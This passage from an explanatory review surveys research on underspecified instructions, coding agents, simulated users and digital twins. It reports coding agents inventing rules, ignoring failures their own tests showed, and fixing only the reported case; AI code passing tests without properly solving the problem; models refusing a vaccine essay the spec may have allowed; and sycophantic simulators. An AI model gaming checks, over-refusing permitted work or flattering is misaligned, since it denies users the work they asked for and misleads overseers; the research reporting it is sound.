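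*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent, a model that can act on its own, to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may follow the request exactly and buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, leaving the traveller with a ticket they never wanted.

### Why specifications leave things out

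The traveller's dislike of long layovers is an unstated default, a preference so obvious to the author that they don't think to write it down. They probably also don't want to change airports in the middle of the night or land a day after their meeting, and they couldn't list every such preference. A model can guess most of these from general knowledge, but not how much this traveller would pay to avoid a ten-hour wait.

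Clauses can also conflict. If the traveller asks for a cheap ticket and a short journey, the cheapest ticket may not be the quickest, and the request contains no rule for weighing price against speed. Adding clauses doesn't always help, because each new one can conflict with those already there.

People who write specifications discover some of what they want only when they see a result. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, asked people to describe which email addresses a website should accept. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk but later accepted "user@domain.edu", probably because they had not thought of university addresses until they saw one.

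An author may also lack a fact that changes what the task requires. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The shop's logs show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so the new module will charge customers twice. The owner would object to the double charges but doesn't know that the request will cause them.

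Liu and colleagues analysed 100 real coding sessions and found that 56% of users' first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. An agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that emerged later from the project itself, but it would have had to ask or guess for most of the rest.

### Instructions compared with choices

People can show a model some of their past choices instead of describing what they want. Ellis and Huang compared the two methods in an experiment with 267 adults in the United States. Each participant chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. One pair, for example, offered a certain prize or an 80% chance of a larger one. Participants then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them, and they could see their own choices as they wrote.

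Participants then chose between 13 new, similar pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted these choices twice, once from the participant's earlier choices and once from their written instructions. Participants had a reason to write the instructions carefully, because the agent's picks could decide which lottery they played for a bonus. They didn't know that Ellis and Huang would use their new choices to score the agent, so they had no reason to make those choices match their instructions.

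| What Claude had to go on | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's choices in two easy pairs | 68% |
| Instructions the person wrote | 71% |
| Instructions Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The three-point advantage of choices over instructions was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Choices in two pairs were enough for Claude to predict as well as it did from the instructions, provided the pairs weren't easy. Easy pairs revealed less, probably because most people answer them the same way. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, was right 75% of the time, so Claude used the choices about as well as a formula designed for the purpose.

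The size of the gap depended on the person. Some participants preferred a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but preferred a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. This violates standard theory, because the second pair is the same as the first with both chances divided by four. Participants who made no such reversals showed no significant gap between the two methods. With each additional reversal, accuracy fell by 4.1 points for instructions and 2.6 points for choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who make these reversals have more complicated preferences, which they can act on more easily than describe.

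Descriptions written by Claude support the idea that the problem lay in the participants' own descriptions. Claude received a participant's 13 choices and the same directions as the participant, then described that person's preferences. Predictions from these descriptions were not significantly less accurate than predictions from the choices themselves, so a text can contain nearly all the useful information in the choices. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants'.

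Claude needed people's choices to write these descriptions, so the result doesn't show that a model without them could describe people's preferences better than people can themselves. GPT-5.4 wrote less useful descriptions when Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with it. Its descriptions led to 71% accuracy, no better than people's own, while GPT-5.4 reached 74% with Claude's descriptions.

Participants also had to pick one of the two methods for an agent that would act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the one that turned out to be more accurate, which is not significantly better than chance. People who picked the instructions expected them to be more accurate, but on average the choices were. This test may understate people's self-knowledge because it used only 13 new pairs. A single answer moves a person's score by almost eight percentage points, so someone could pick the method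 that would be more accurate in the long run and still appear to have picked wrongly.

### What three points on lotteries mean for software

Instructions raised accuracy by six percentage points over knowing nothing about the person, and choices raised it by nine. The three-point difference is half the gain from instructions, though it amounts to only about 0.4 of a question out of 13. There may also be little room for improvement, because people don't always choose consistently, and this limits how accurate any prediction can be, just as noisy ratings do.

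The experiment therefore shows that short descriptions of a fairly simple preference lose information that a few choices contain. It doesn't show that a client should replace a specification with examples, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, which made past choices unusually informative. Someone ordering a booking system hasn't made 13 earlier choices between booking systems. If they prefer one of two designs, a model can't tell from that alone which of the many differences mattered to them. A sentence such as "never store card numbers" can convey a requirement that would take many choices to reveal.

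The gap could also be wider for software than for lotteries. A lottery consists of a few prizes and their probabilities, but a program or a web page has far more features that an author could forget to mention. But the gap could be narrower for a serious specification, because someone can spend days writing one, while the participants wrote only about 40 words each. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters most, and Ellis and Huang leave more complex choices to future research.

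The experiment also scored both methods against people's later choices, so it couldn't detect cases where someone's instructions described what they wanted better than their choices did.

A designer could give a model both the client's brief and some pages that the client has accepted or rejected. The result would depend partly on the model. When models were given both written instructions and examples, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%.

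### Requirements a model could find for itself

A coding agent can often discover what its user left out by reading the project's code and records. Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks to test this, 40 in software and 24 in research. Each task has five requirements that an agent can discover by reading the files or running experiments. A simulated user, who knows only part of what the task requires, gives the first instruction, which covers at most two of the five. For comparison, each model also attempted every task with all the requirements written out.

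The table shows how often five of the models met all five requirements.

| Model | Full instruction | Partial instruction, first attempt | Partial instruction, up to four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3% | 28.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3% | 25.0% | 60.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 75.0% | 21.9% | 59.4% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1% | 10.9% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 64.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% |

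All eight stronger models in the study lost between 53 and 67 points on the first attempt. These scores count only complete successes, so the loss is larger than it would be for any one requirement. Kimi-K3 met 92% of the individual requirements with the full instruction and 69% with the partial one. If it met each requirement independently at those rates, it would meet all five 67% of the time with the full instruction (0.922⁵) and 15% with the partial one (0.688⁵). Meeting four requirements out of five may still not be good enough, for example if missing the fifth means a shop charges its customers twice.

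The models can infer some unstated requirements if the prompt encourages them to. Liu and colleagues compared a prompt that told the models to treat the user's instruction as the complete specification with one that told them to treat it as evidence and investigate the project. The second prompt raised the share of requirements met on the first attempt by 16 to 34 points. When the models also had to write a plan before starting work, the share of tasks completed stayed the same or fell for all three models tested this way, often because they stopped exploring too early.

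After a failed attempt, the simulated user described one consequence, such as an order charged twice. The eight models fixed 45% of the reported problems in their next attempt and another 15% in the one after that, but fixed the remaining 40% in neither. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed episodes, including some from weaker models. In 25, the agent had invented a rule instead of using one that the project documented. In 21, the agent's own test run had shown the problem, but the agent never fixed it. In 11, the agent fixed the case that the user had reported, but its code still violated the underlying rule.

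These failures show that models often fail even when the project contains the information they need. The size of the losses is less informative about everyday work, because Liu and colleagues designed every task so that the user omits at least three of the five requirements. They also didn't test any Claude or Gemini models.

### Asking the author

When the project doesn't contain the answer, a model can ask the person. Li and colleagues tested this in 2023 with GPT-4 and 388 participants. Each participant had to communicate which articles they liked to read, when they thought it was acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some wrote a paragraph, and some of those assigned to articles judged ready-made examples instead. GPT-4 interviewed the others for up to five minutes, using open questions, yes-or-no questions or invented examples for them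 to judge. It then used each participant's responses to predict how that person would answer new questions on the same subject.

Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs in all three areas, although the difference for moral questions could have been chance. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing. For email addresses, predictions were slightly worse with people's written descriptions than with none. This may also have been chance, but the participant who accepted an address that broke their own rule shows how a description could make predictions worse.

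A coding model has to notice that something is missing before it can ask about it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 problem reports from real software projects. GPT-4o shortened each report, removing much of the detail. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user, who answered only from the full report and otherwise said it didn't have the information. The coding model then tried to fix the problem with the full report, with the short one, or with the short one and a chance to question the simulated user.

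Asking questions raised the success rate by up to 74% relative to working from the short report alone. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, reaching 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. But in this part of the study, the prompt required the models to ask. Without that requirement, they almost never did, even when the report was missing a lot of information.

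Vijayvargiya and colleagues then let the models choose whether to ask questions and gave each one either a full or a shortened report. The table shows two kinds of error under prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees.

| Model and prompt | Asked although the report was complete | Didn't ask although details were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, told it could ask | 8% | 44% |
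| Claude Sonnet 4, told that asking was critical | 3% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told that asking was critical | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, told that asking was critical | 0% | 100% |

Stronger encouragement to ask questions helped Claude Sonnet 4 distinguish complete reports from incomplete ones. Llama asked about nearly everything, which would annoy a user who had written a complete report, and Qwen never asked. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at deciding when to ask.

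The quality of the questions mattered too. Llama asked vague ones, such as whether any workarounds existed, and got little information. DeepSeek-v2 asked about details of the code that a user often wouldn't know. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first, then asked about behaviour that only the user could describe. Claude Sonnet 4 obtained nearly as much information this way as Qwen did, with about four questions to Qwen's six.

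These gains probably overstate how much asking questions would help with real users. The simulated user had a complete answer, never lost patience and knew which files needed changing. The shop owner in the payment example couldn't have told an agent that timed-out payments usually go through, however good its questions were. An agent could have found this in the logs and then asked something the owner could answer, such as whether a customer should ever pay twice for one order.

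Real users also add and change requirements during the work, so *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) turns 75 coding tasks into longer sessions in which a simulated developer gives new instructions and the agent must revise its earlier work. Other research tries to improve the questions models ask. Vijayvargiya and colleagues concluded that prompts alone were not enough and models needed dedicated training. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses rewards to encourage better clarifying questions about software tasks.

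### Code that passes its tests

Programmers often write part of a specification as automated tests, which run the code and check its output. These tests leave little doubt about whether a program does what they check, but a program can pass every test and still not be what its owner wants.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often this happens. METR, which evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a software project accepts) to review 296 changes written by AI agents for three well-known projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. Of these changes, 265 had passed the project's tests.

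The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided the models' approval rates by this human baseline, so an approval rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

Many of the rejections were for poor code quality, such as needless length or failure to follow the project's conventions. This fits the earlier finding that model judges give too little weight to clear, explicit code. Other changes broke something elsewhere in the project, or passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. The tests had not covered these failures.

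Failing the tests predicted the maintainers' verdict much better than passing them did. METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 problems. It found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change for only one of those problems. A developer can therefore discard most failing code without asking anyone, but can't assume that passing code is ready to use.

The comparison between people and models is unequal. Human programmers usually revise a change after a reviewer comments on it, while the agents had a single attempt. The maintainers worked without some of their usual automated checks, although METR helped the agents by asking reviewers to overlook missing tests. METR doesn't claim the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompts or feedback could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from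 2025.

METR had seen a similar pattern in an earlier exercise with one model and 18 tasks. Its figures aren't comparable with the later ones, because METR's own staff did the reviewing and the changes averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later exercise.

The 68% baseline also limits what any specification could achieve. Maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes their own projects had once accepted. Standards may have shifted since then, and reviewers differ. More detailed tests can help people agree on a result, as the rubric trees for web pages did, but they can't predict which of two acceptable styles a particular reviewer will insist on.

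### Criteria that differ from user to user

Many people choose between models by "vibe-testing", which means trying each model on a few of their own tasks and seeing which they like better. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 mostly technical users for *From Feelings to Metrics* and found that 82% had done this. Asked how they judged the answers, 92% mentioned correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well the answer fitted their workflow. Itzhak and colleagues found similar criteria in 40 public comparisons from blogs, forums and video reviews.

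These criteria seldom appear in the request. To measure the effect of including them, Itzhak and colleagues invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and wrote down what each would value. A model rewrote standard programming problems as each user might phrase them, and model judges chose between two programs from that user's point of view. If only one program worked, it won automatically.

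For the beginner, the judges preferred GPT-5.1 to the smaller GPT-OSS-20B only 3% of the time with the original problems, but 77% of the time with the rewritten ones. For the advanced developer, the preference for GPT-5.1 fell from 91% to 58%. Rewording the problems without adding anything about the user had little effect. GPT-5.1 often gave short answers by default, while GPT-OSS-20B explained its code like a tutor. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.1 could also write for a beginner, but the original problems didn't indicate that it should.

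The figures come almost entirely from model judges. Six graduate students agreed with the judges 89% of the time on a small set of answers to the original problems, but the check on the rewritten problems was inconclusive. Rewriting also made the problems longer and added constraints. Real beginners might therefore change their preference less than the judges did. Still, the experiment is some reason to mention in the request who the answer is for, which takes little effort.

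### Finding clauses that models read differently

AI companies also write specifications for how their models should behave. These documents have to cover a very wide range of requests, so their writers can't check every combination of clauses by hand. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) looks for weak points in specifications by finding requests that different models answer very differently.

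The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values, such as diplomatic cooperation, and had models write requests that set one value against another. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve costs, with no caveats. The final set contained more than 300,000 requests. Twelve models answered each one, and Claude 4 Opus rated every answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it).

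Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve ratings, calculated separately for each of the two values. They used the larger result and counted 1.5 or more as high. For example, the standard deviation is exactly 1.5 if six models favour a value as strongly as possible (6) and six are neutral (3). More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement.

Models from different companies follow different rules, so disagreement among all twelve doesn't necessarily mean that any one specification is flawed. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked separately at five OpenAI models, which share a published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which was itself one of the five, judged by majority vote whether each answer complied with it. All five answers were judged to violate the specification for 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and 5.1%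 of requests where the five models disagreed strongly. The rate was 9.7% in the group with the most disagreement and 0.7% in the group with the least.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this points to a problem in the specification, because five very different answers would be unlikely to all break the rules for a request if those rules were clear. In some cases, they found that no answer could satisfy all the relevant clauses. For example, one clause requires models to assume good intentions from users, while others restrict dangerous information. When a request might come from a researcher or someone planning harm, refusing can break the first clause and helping can break the others.

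The evaluators also interpreted the specification differently. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the answer supplied one. OpenAI's o3 accepted the answer because everything in the course was accurate. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. Both readings are defensible, so an example showing whether omissions count as inaccuracies could make the clause clearer.

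The link between disagreement and flawed clauses is weaker than it looks from the percentages. An answer failed the check if the evaluators thought it broke a rule or called it ambiguous, so some failures reflect the evaluators' doubts about unclear wording. Difficult requests could also lead to both varied answers and strict verdicts even when the rules contain no contradiction. Even the requests with the most disagreement had at least one passing answer more than 90% of the time. The method is therefore better for choosing which clauses people should reread than for proving that a clause is faulty.

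Looking for disagreement between models also misses problems on which the models agree. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Yet Zhang and colleagues point out that the specification also includes an instruction to present views from across the spectrum of opinion, and an example in which a model should write a tobacco company's business plan without moralising. Only the people who wrote the specification can say whether they wanted the essay written.

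## Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

For many of the coding agents that had to ask about missing requirements, the user was a language model that never showed impatience. Researchers also use simulated users to test customer-service agents, train assistants and answer surveys.

### How to build a simulated user

The most common way to simulate a user is to describe a role in the prompt. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) told a model that it was a human user, gave it a goal such as rewriting a text concisely, and asked it not to be too detailed. They also tried starting from a real person's opening message and adding a random trait such as impatience.

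Researchers can instead build a digital twin by giving the model a record of one real person, such as an interview or past survey answers, and asking it to answer as that person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, put a person's answers to more than 500 questions, about 128,000 characters, into each twin's prompt. A summary about a tenth as long worked about as well.

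Researchers can also train a model on real conversations. Suh and colleagues trained one to write the user's next message instead of the assistant's, using WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Training takes far more human data than writing a role description, but the model can learn habits that nobody would think to describe.

### Matching a person, an average or a spread

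A simulation can match individual people, a group's average or the spread of opinion within the group, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. Suppose ten customers of the shoe shop rate the new page from 0 to 10. Five dislike the countdown clock and give the page a 2, and the other five like the clock and give the page an 8. The table compares their ratings with those from three simulations of the same ten people.

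| | Five who dislike the clock | Five who like it | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Everyone simulated as average | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Opinions given to the wrong people | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Everyone two points too kind | 4 | 10 | 7 | 3 |

If every simulated customer has the average opinion, the average is exactly right, but the designer would conclude that nobody minds the clock. If the simulation assigns opinions to the wrong customers, the average and the spread are right, but a shop that used it to decide who sees the clock would show it to the customers who hate it. If every simulated customer rates two points too high, the spread is right but the average is wrong.

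As with reviewers' scores, the most accurate predictions of individuals vary less than the real answers. Let σ be the standard deviation of people's answers, sσ that of the simulated answers, and r the correlation between the two. If the averages match, the mean squared error is

σ² × (1 + s² − 2rs)

which is smallest when s = r. If r is 0.2, the best predictions have only a fifth of the human spread, and their error is 0.96σ². Giving the simulated answers the full human spread raises the error to 1.6σ², which is worse than the 1.0σ² from giving everyone the average answer. Unless a simulation predicts individuals very well, its designer therefore has to choose between accurate guesses about each person and a realistic crowd.

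### Customers who are too easy to serve

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people on τ-bench (tau-bench), a set of customer-service tasks for AI agents. The agent works for an airline or a shop, can look up and change bookings or orders, and must follow the company's rules. A model normally plays the customer, but Zhou and colleagues had 451 people do it on 165 tasks, split into three groups that each covered every task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

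Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them cover behaviour: communication style, how much information the user gives at once, how the user handles uncertainty, and how the user reacts when something goes wrong. Each behaviour score averages several measures, such as the share of messages that are polite. If the simulator's value on a measure is M and the human value is H, the score is

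100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so it scores 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 48 out of 100, on that measure.

The fifth score compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and human customers, at each of five levels of difficulty. People also answered a survey about the agent after each conversation, and the sixth score compares their answers with the simulators' ratings of the same conversations.

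The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Zhou and colleagues got 92.7 when they compared the human groups with one another. About two-thirds of the gap came from communication style and ratings. The four behaviour scores use overall rates, so they test only group averages, and a simulator whose customers all behaved identically could still do well on them.

Simulated customers tended to write more than people did and to volunteer details such as order numbers early. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers also complained less. The agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people, up to 77.8% of the time compared with 63.6%.

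Success here means passing an automatic check of the final database. People thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, so the figures don't measure customer satisfaction.

The simulators also rated the agent too highly. GPT-5.1, which Zhou and colleagues examined in detail, overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the length of the scale, and its overall score by 18%. It also greatly overestimated people's willingness to use the agent again. The exception was task completion, which it judged slightly more strictly than people did.

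More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index and the much stronger GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, while GPT-4o did no better than the smaller GPT-4o mini. Higher general capability went with a higher index only within the GPT series. In a small trial with GPT-5 mini, a prompt describing the known faults made some behaviours more human, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

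The human customers were also playing a role, asking for flights and refunds they didn't need. Real customers may therefore be less patient, and the simulators may fall further short of them than measured.

### Behaviours that simulators miss or invent

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated users vary as much as real ones. The researchers took real WildChat conversations about coding and writing, extracted each user's goal, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals in new conversations. A language model then described each user's behaviour, such as how they made requests and responded to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour and compared the share of real users in each cluster with the share of simulated users.

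They summarised the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Two samples of real users had a divergence of 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best general-purpose models, had a divergence of 0.246 on coding and 0.466 on writing.

A simulator can fail to reproduce what real users do, or it can produce behaviour that is rare among them. Mehri and colleagues measured both errors and found them about equally large for most simulators. Making simulated users more varied would therefore not be enough, because the added behaviour might be unrealistic. Combining two simulators that behaved differently matched real users more closely than using either alone.

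Some of the gap may come from the assistants. The real users talked to older OpenAI models and the simulated users talked to a 2026 Qwen model, so the two groups were probably reacting to different kinds of responses.

A simulator that does well in one setting can do badly in another. One small model trained to imitate people, humanlm-opinion, matched the best general-purpose models on coding conversations but scored only 46.9 on the User-Sim Index. Zhou and colleagues think models of this kind had trouble following the complicated customer roles.

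### How the simulator changes the assistant

Developers also use simulated users to train assistants, so an unrealistic simulator can affect the assistant people eventually use. Suh and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. Model judges scored each conversation, and training adjusted the assistant to raise its score. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with two of the assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

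| Assistant | Judges' score with the role-playing user | Judges' score with the user trained on conversations | Preferred by people to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the user trained on conversations | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

With the role-playing user, the two trained assistants seemed equally good and far better than the untrained one, but people noticed an improvement in only one of them. The simulated user trained on real conversations revealed this difference. Even then, the assistant in which people noticed no improvement appeared to gain 12 points. Some of that gain may reflect the judges' taste, since the same judges had scored the assistants during training.

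More realistic role-playing helped somewhat. On WildBench, a set of real requests for which other models judged the replies, the assistant trained with the basic role-playing user beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Adding real opening messages and personality traits raised this to 61.3%, and using a simulated user trained on conversations raised it to 68.4%. Using a larger model for the user trained on conversations raised the rate further, to 75.0%, but a larger model made no significant difference for the role-playing user.

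The assistants had 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and people tested them only on writing. On WildBench's maths and coding requests, using the trained simulated user instead of the basic role-playing one made no significant difference, probably because success there depends more on solving the problem than on dealing with the user.

### Digital twins of survey respondents

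In 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each and built a twin from each transcript. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the twins reached a normalised accuracy of 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, compared with 0.74 for models given only demographic details. On economic games, the twins reached only 0.66. Normalised accuracy divides the twin's accuracy by how consistently the person repeats their own answers when asked again. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the twin matches 66%, the normalised accuracy is 0.66 / 0.80, or about 0.83.

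In 2025, Toubia and colleagues published Twin-2K-500, a set of survey records from 2,058 Americans. Twins built from these records were 72% accurate, or 88% after the same adjustment. Peng and colleagues invited these people back for 19 new studies and gave their twins the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as privacy, politics and luxury goods.

Jia, Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test with newer models in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026). They used Dutch people's records from before 2023 to predict the same people's later answers. The table shows their results for GPT-5.4 on one set of surveys, next to those of Peng and colleagues.

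| Study and information given | Individual answers | Group results |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, demographics only | Accuracy 0.746, correlation 0.145 | |
| Peng and colleagues, full record | Accuracy 0.748, correlation 0.197 | Averages off by 0.35 standard deviations; spread too narrow on 154 of 164 outcomes |
| Jia and colleagues, nothing about the person | 47.8% exact matches | Distance from human answer distribution 0.530 |
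| Jia and colleagues, profile and relevant past answers | 53.1% exact matches | Distance from human answer distribution 0.306 |

Peng and colleagues defined accuracy as 1 minus the average error divided by the length of the scale. Random answers score 0.629 on this measure, and a model given no information about the person scores 0.734, so the hundreds of personal answers added very little accuracy. They did make the twins better at distinguishing people, raising the correlation from 0.080 with no personal information to 0.197, but this is still weak. Noise in people's own answers explains only part of the weakness. Even if the reliability of those answers were as low as 0.5, the corrected correlation would be only 0.28.

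The group averages were not very accurate either. The twins estimated the average opinion about as well as a poll of five people would. The average of n people's answers typically misses the true average by about 0.8σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of individual answers, and this matches the twins' error of 0.35σ when n is about 5. Peng and colleagues compare the twins to a poll of ten, but they squared the average error instead of averaging the squared errors, which gives too low a figure.

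In the Dutch study, personal information improved the group results much more than the individual ones. Without it, a model tends to give the majority answer every time, which is often right for one person but makes the group look unanimous. But when Jia and colleagues sorted the real people into types by their answers and did the same with the simulated people, the two groupings still matched little better than chance in nearly every version. A company using the simulated people to identify types of customer would find the wrong ones.

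Peng's results differ from Park's partly because the two studies calculated correlations differently. Park and colleagues calculated them across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question. Suppose nearly everyone strongly supports clean water and opposes higher rents. A twin that only reproduces these shared opinions will have a high correlation across questions, but it can't predict who is more likely to buy a product.

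Earlier tests may also have been easier because they used questions the models had seen in training. In one of the new studies, people tended to keep the option already selected for them, but the twins did not. The twins did show this habit strongly in a classic published experiment, probably because its result was in their training data.

The direction of the errors also matters for market research. The twins described targeted advertising as less intrusive than people did and reported using Netflix and TikTok less. On questions with correct answers, they tended to answer correctly more often than the people they represented. A company that surveyed twins instead of customers would underestimate both objections to its advertising and confusion about its fees.

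Newer models haven't fixed this so far. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but their best correlation from any version was 0.232, with the older GPT-4.1. In the Dutch study, the choice of model mattered less than the information it was given about the person, and the type of question mattered more than either.

A twin could be used only for the questions it can answer confidently, with the person answering the rest. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), twins of online survey workers answered only when their confidence was above 75%, which happened on 51% of questions. Their answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, which is equivalent to an accuracy of 0.84 on the measure that Peng and colleagues used. But a twin may be most confident on questions that nearly everyone answers the same way, so this accuracy doesn't necessarily come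 from knowledge of the individual.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Simulated groups have done better at predicting the results of experiments, which are usually differences between two averages. If simulated people overstate their agreement by half a point whether or not they have read a message, subtracting one average from the other cancels the error.

In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this on 70 survey experiments in the United States. They gave GPT-4 the profile of an invented American, the text from one arm of an experiment and the survey question. After repeating this for many profiles, they compared the average answers between arms to get the predicted effects. These had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.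 By the formula used earlier for the contest essays, GPT-4 would put about 82% of random pairs of effects in the right order.

In July 2026, *Nature* published a revised version of *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026). It reports that the correlation between predicted and actual results stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory alone can't explain it. On 15 very large studies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

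The predicted effects were also about twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary on the study by Bickley, an economist. Researchers can still use the predictions to choose between two messages if the model exaggerates both effects equally. But if they use them to plan an experiment, they will recruit too few people, because the number of participants needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. A researcher who expects an effect of 4 points when the real effect is 2 will recruit only a quarter of the people needed.

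Bickley adds that averaging the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* that training a model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments brought its predictions for new studies 36% closer to the distribution of people's answers.

### Is a rough simulation good enough for screening?

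Defenders of simulation reply that it can be useful early on without replacing people. In Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico* (2025), the researcher Anthis is optimistic because even rough methods have had promising results. Anthis also accepts that simulated answers are often biased, sycophantic (too eager to please) or less varied than real ones, and that models don't generalise well to new settings. Zhou and colleagues recommend simulators for quick, repeatable experiments, and Jia and colleagues recommend them for trying out survey questions.

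The results on predicting experiments support this reply best. A researcher with twenty possible messages and money to test five could reasonably let a model help choose the five. But the 82% above is probably too optimistic for this use, because it comes from comparing effects across different experiments, and the effects of messages written for the same purpose are likely to differ less. Screening also worked poorly for the Upworthy headlines, where Maiorano's panel of ten personas found the winner less often than a single generic reader did.

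The case for simulation is weaker for estimating an average opinion, since asking five people is also cheap. Simulation is more useful for survey questions with few possible answers, especially on stable matters such as family, religion and politics. A researcher can partly tell in advance which questions simulation will suit. A statistical model that used only the question's type and subject and the person's background correctly predicted whether GPT-5.4's answer would be right 70.5% of the time, though the answers themselves were right only about 53% of the time.

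When agents are tested with simulated users, a failure is more informative than a success. An agent that can't help a polite customer who supplies every detail will probably also fail with an impatient one who doesn't, provided the simulated customer behaved as intended.

It is less clear whether simulators can rank agents correctly. Zhou and colleagues had people try only one agent, so their study doesn't test this. The training experiment is a reason for caution, because the role-playing user put a trained assistant 20 points above the untrained version even though people had no preference between them.

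Screening is least reliable for finding unusual reactions. Simulated groups tend to leave out the minority whose objections a designer most needs to hear, such as the shoe shop's customers who hate the clock. Adding more simulated customers of the same kind won't restore that minority. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. For a web page, the designer could start by showing the draft to a few customers who have complained before.

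## Do ratings and choices show what people want?

Most of the experiments so far scored a model against people's ratings or choices. A model could match these perfectly and still not give people what they want, because ratings and choices also depend on advertising, impulse and habit, and raters may favour answers that agree with them.

### Ratings and expectations

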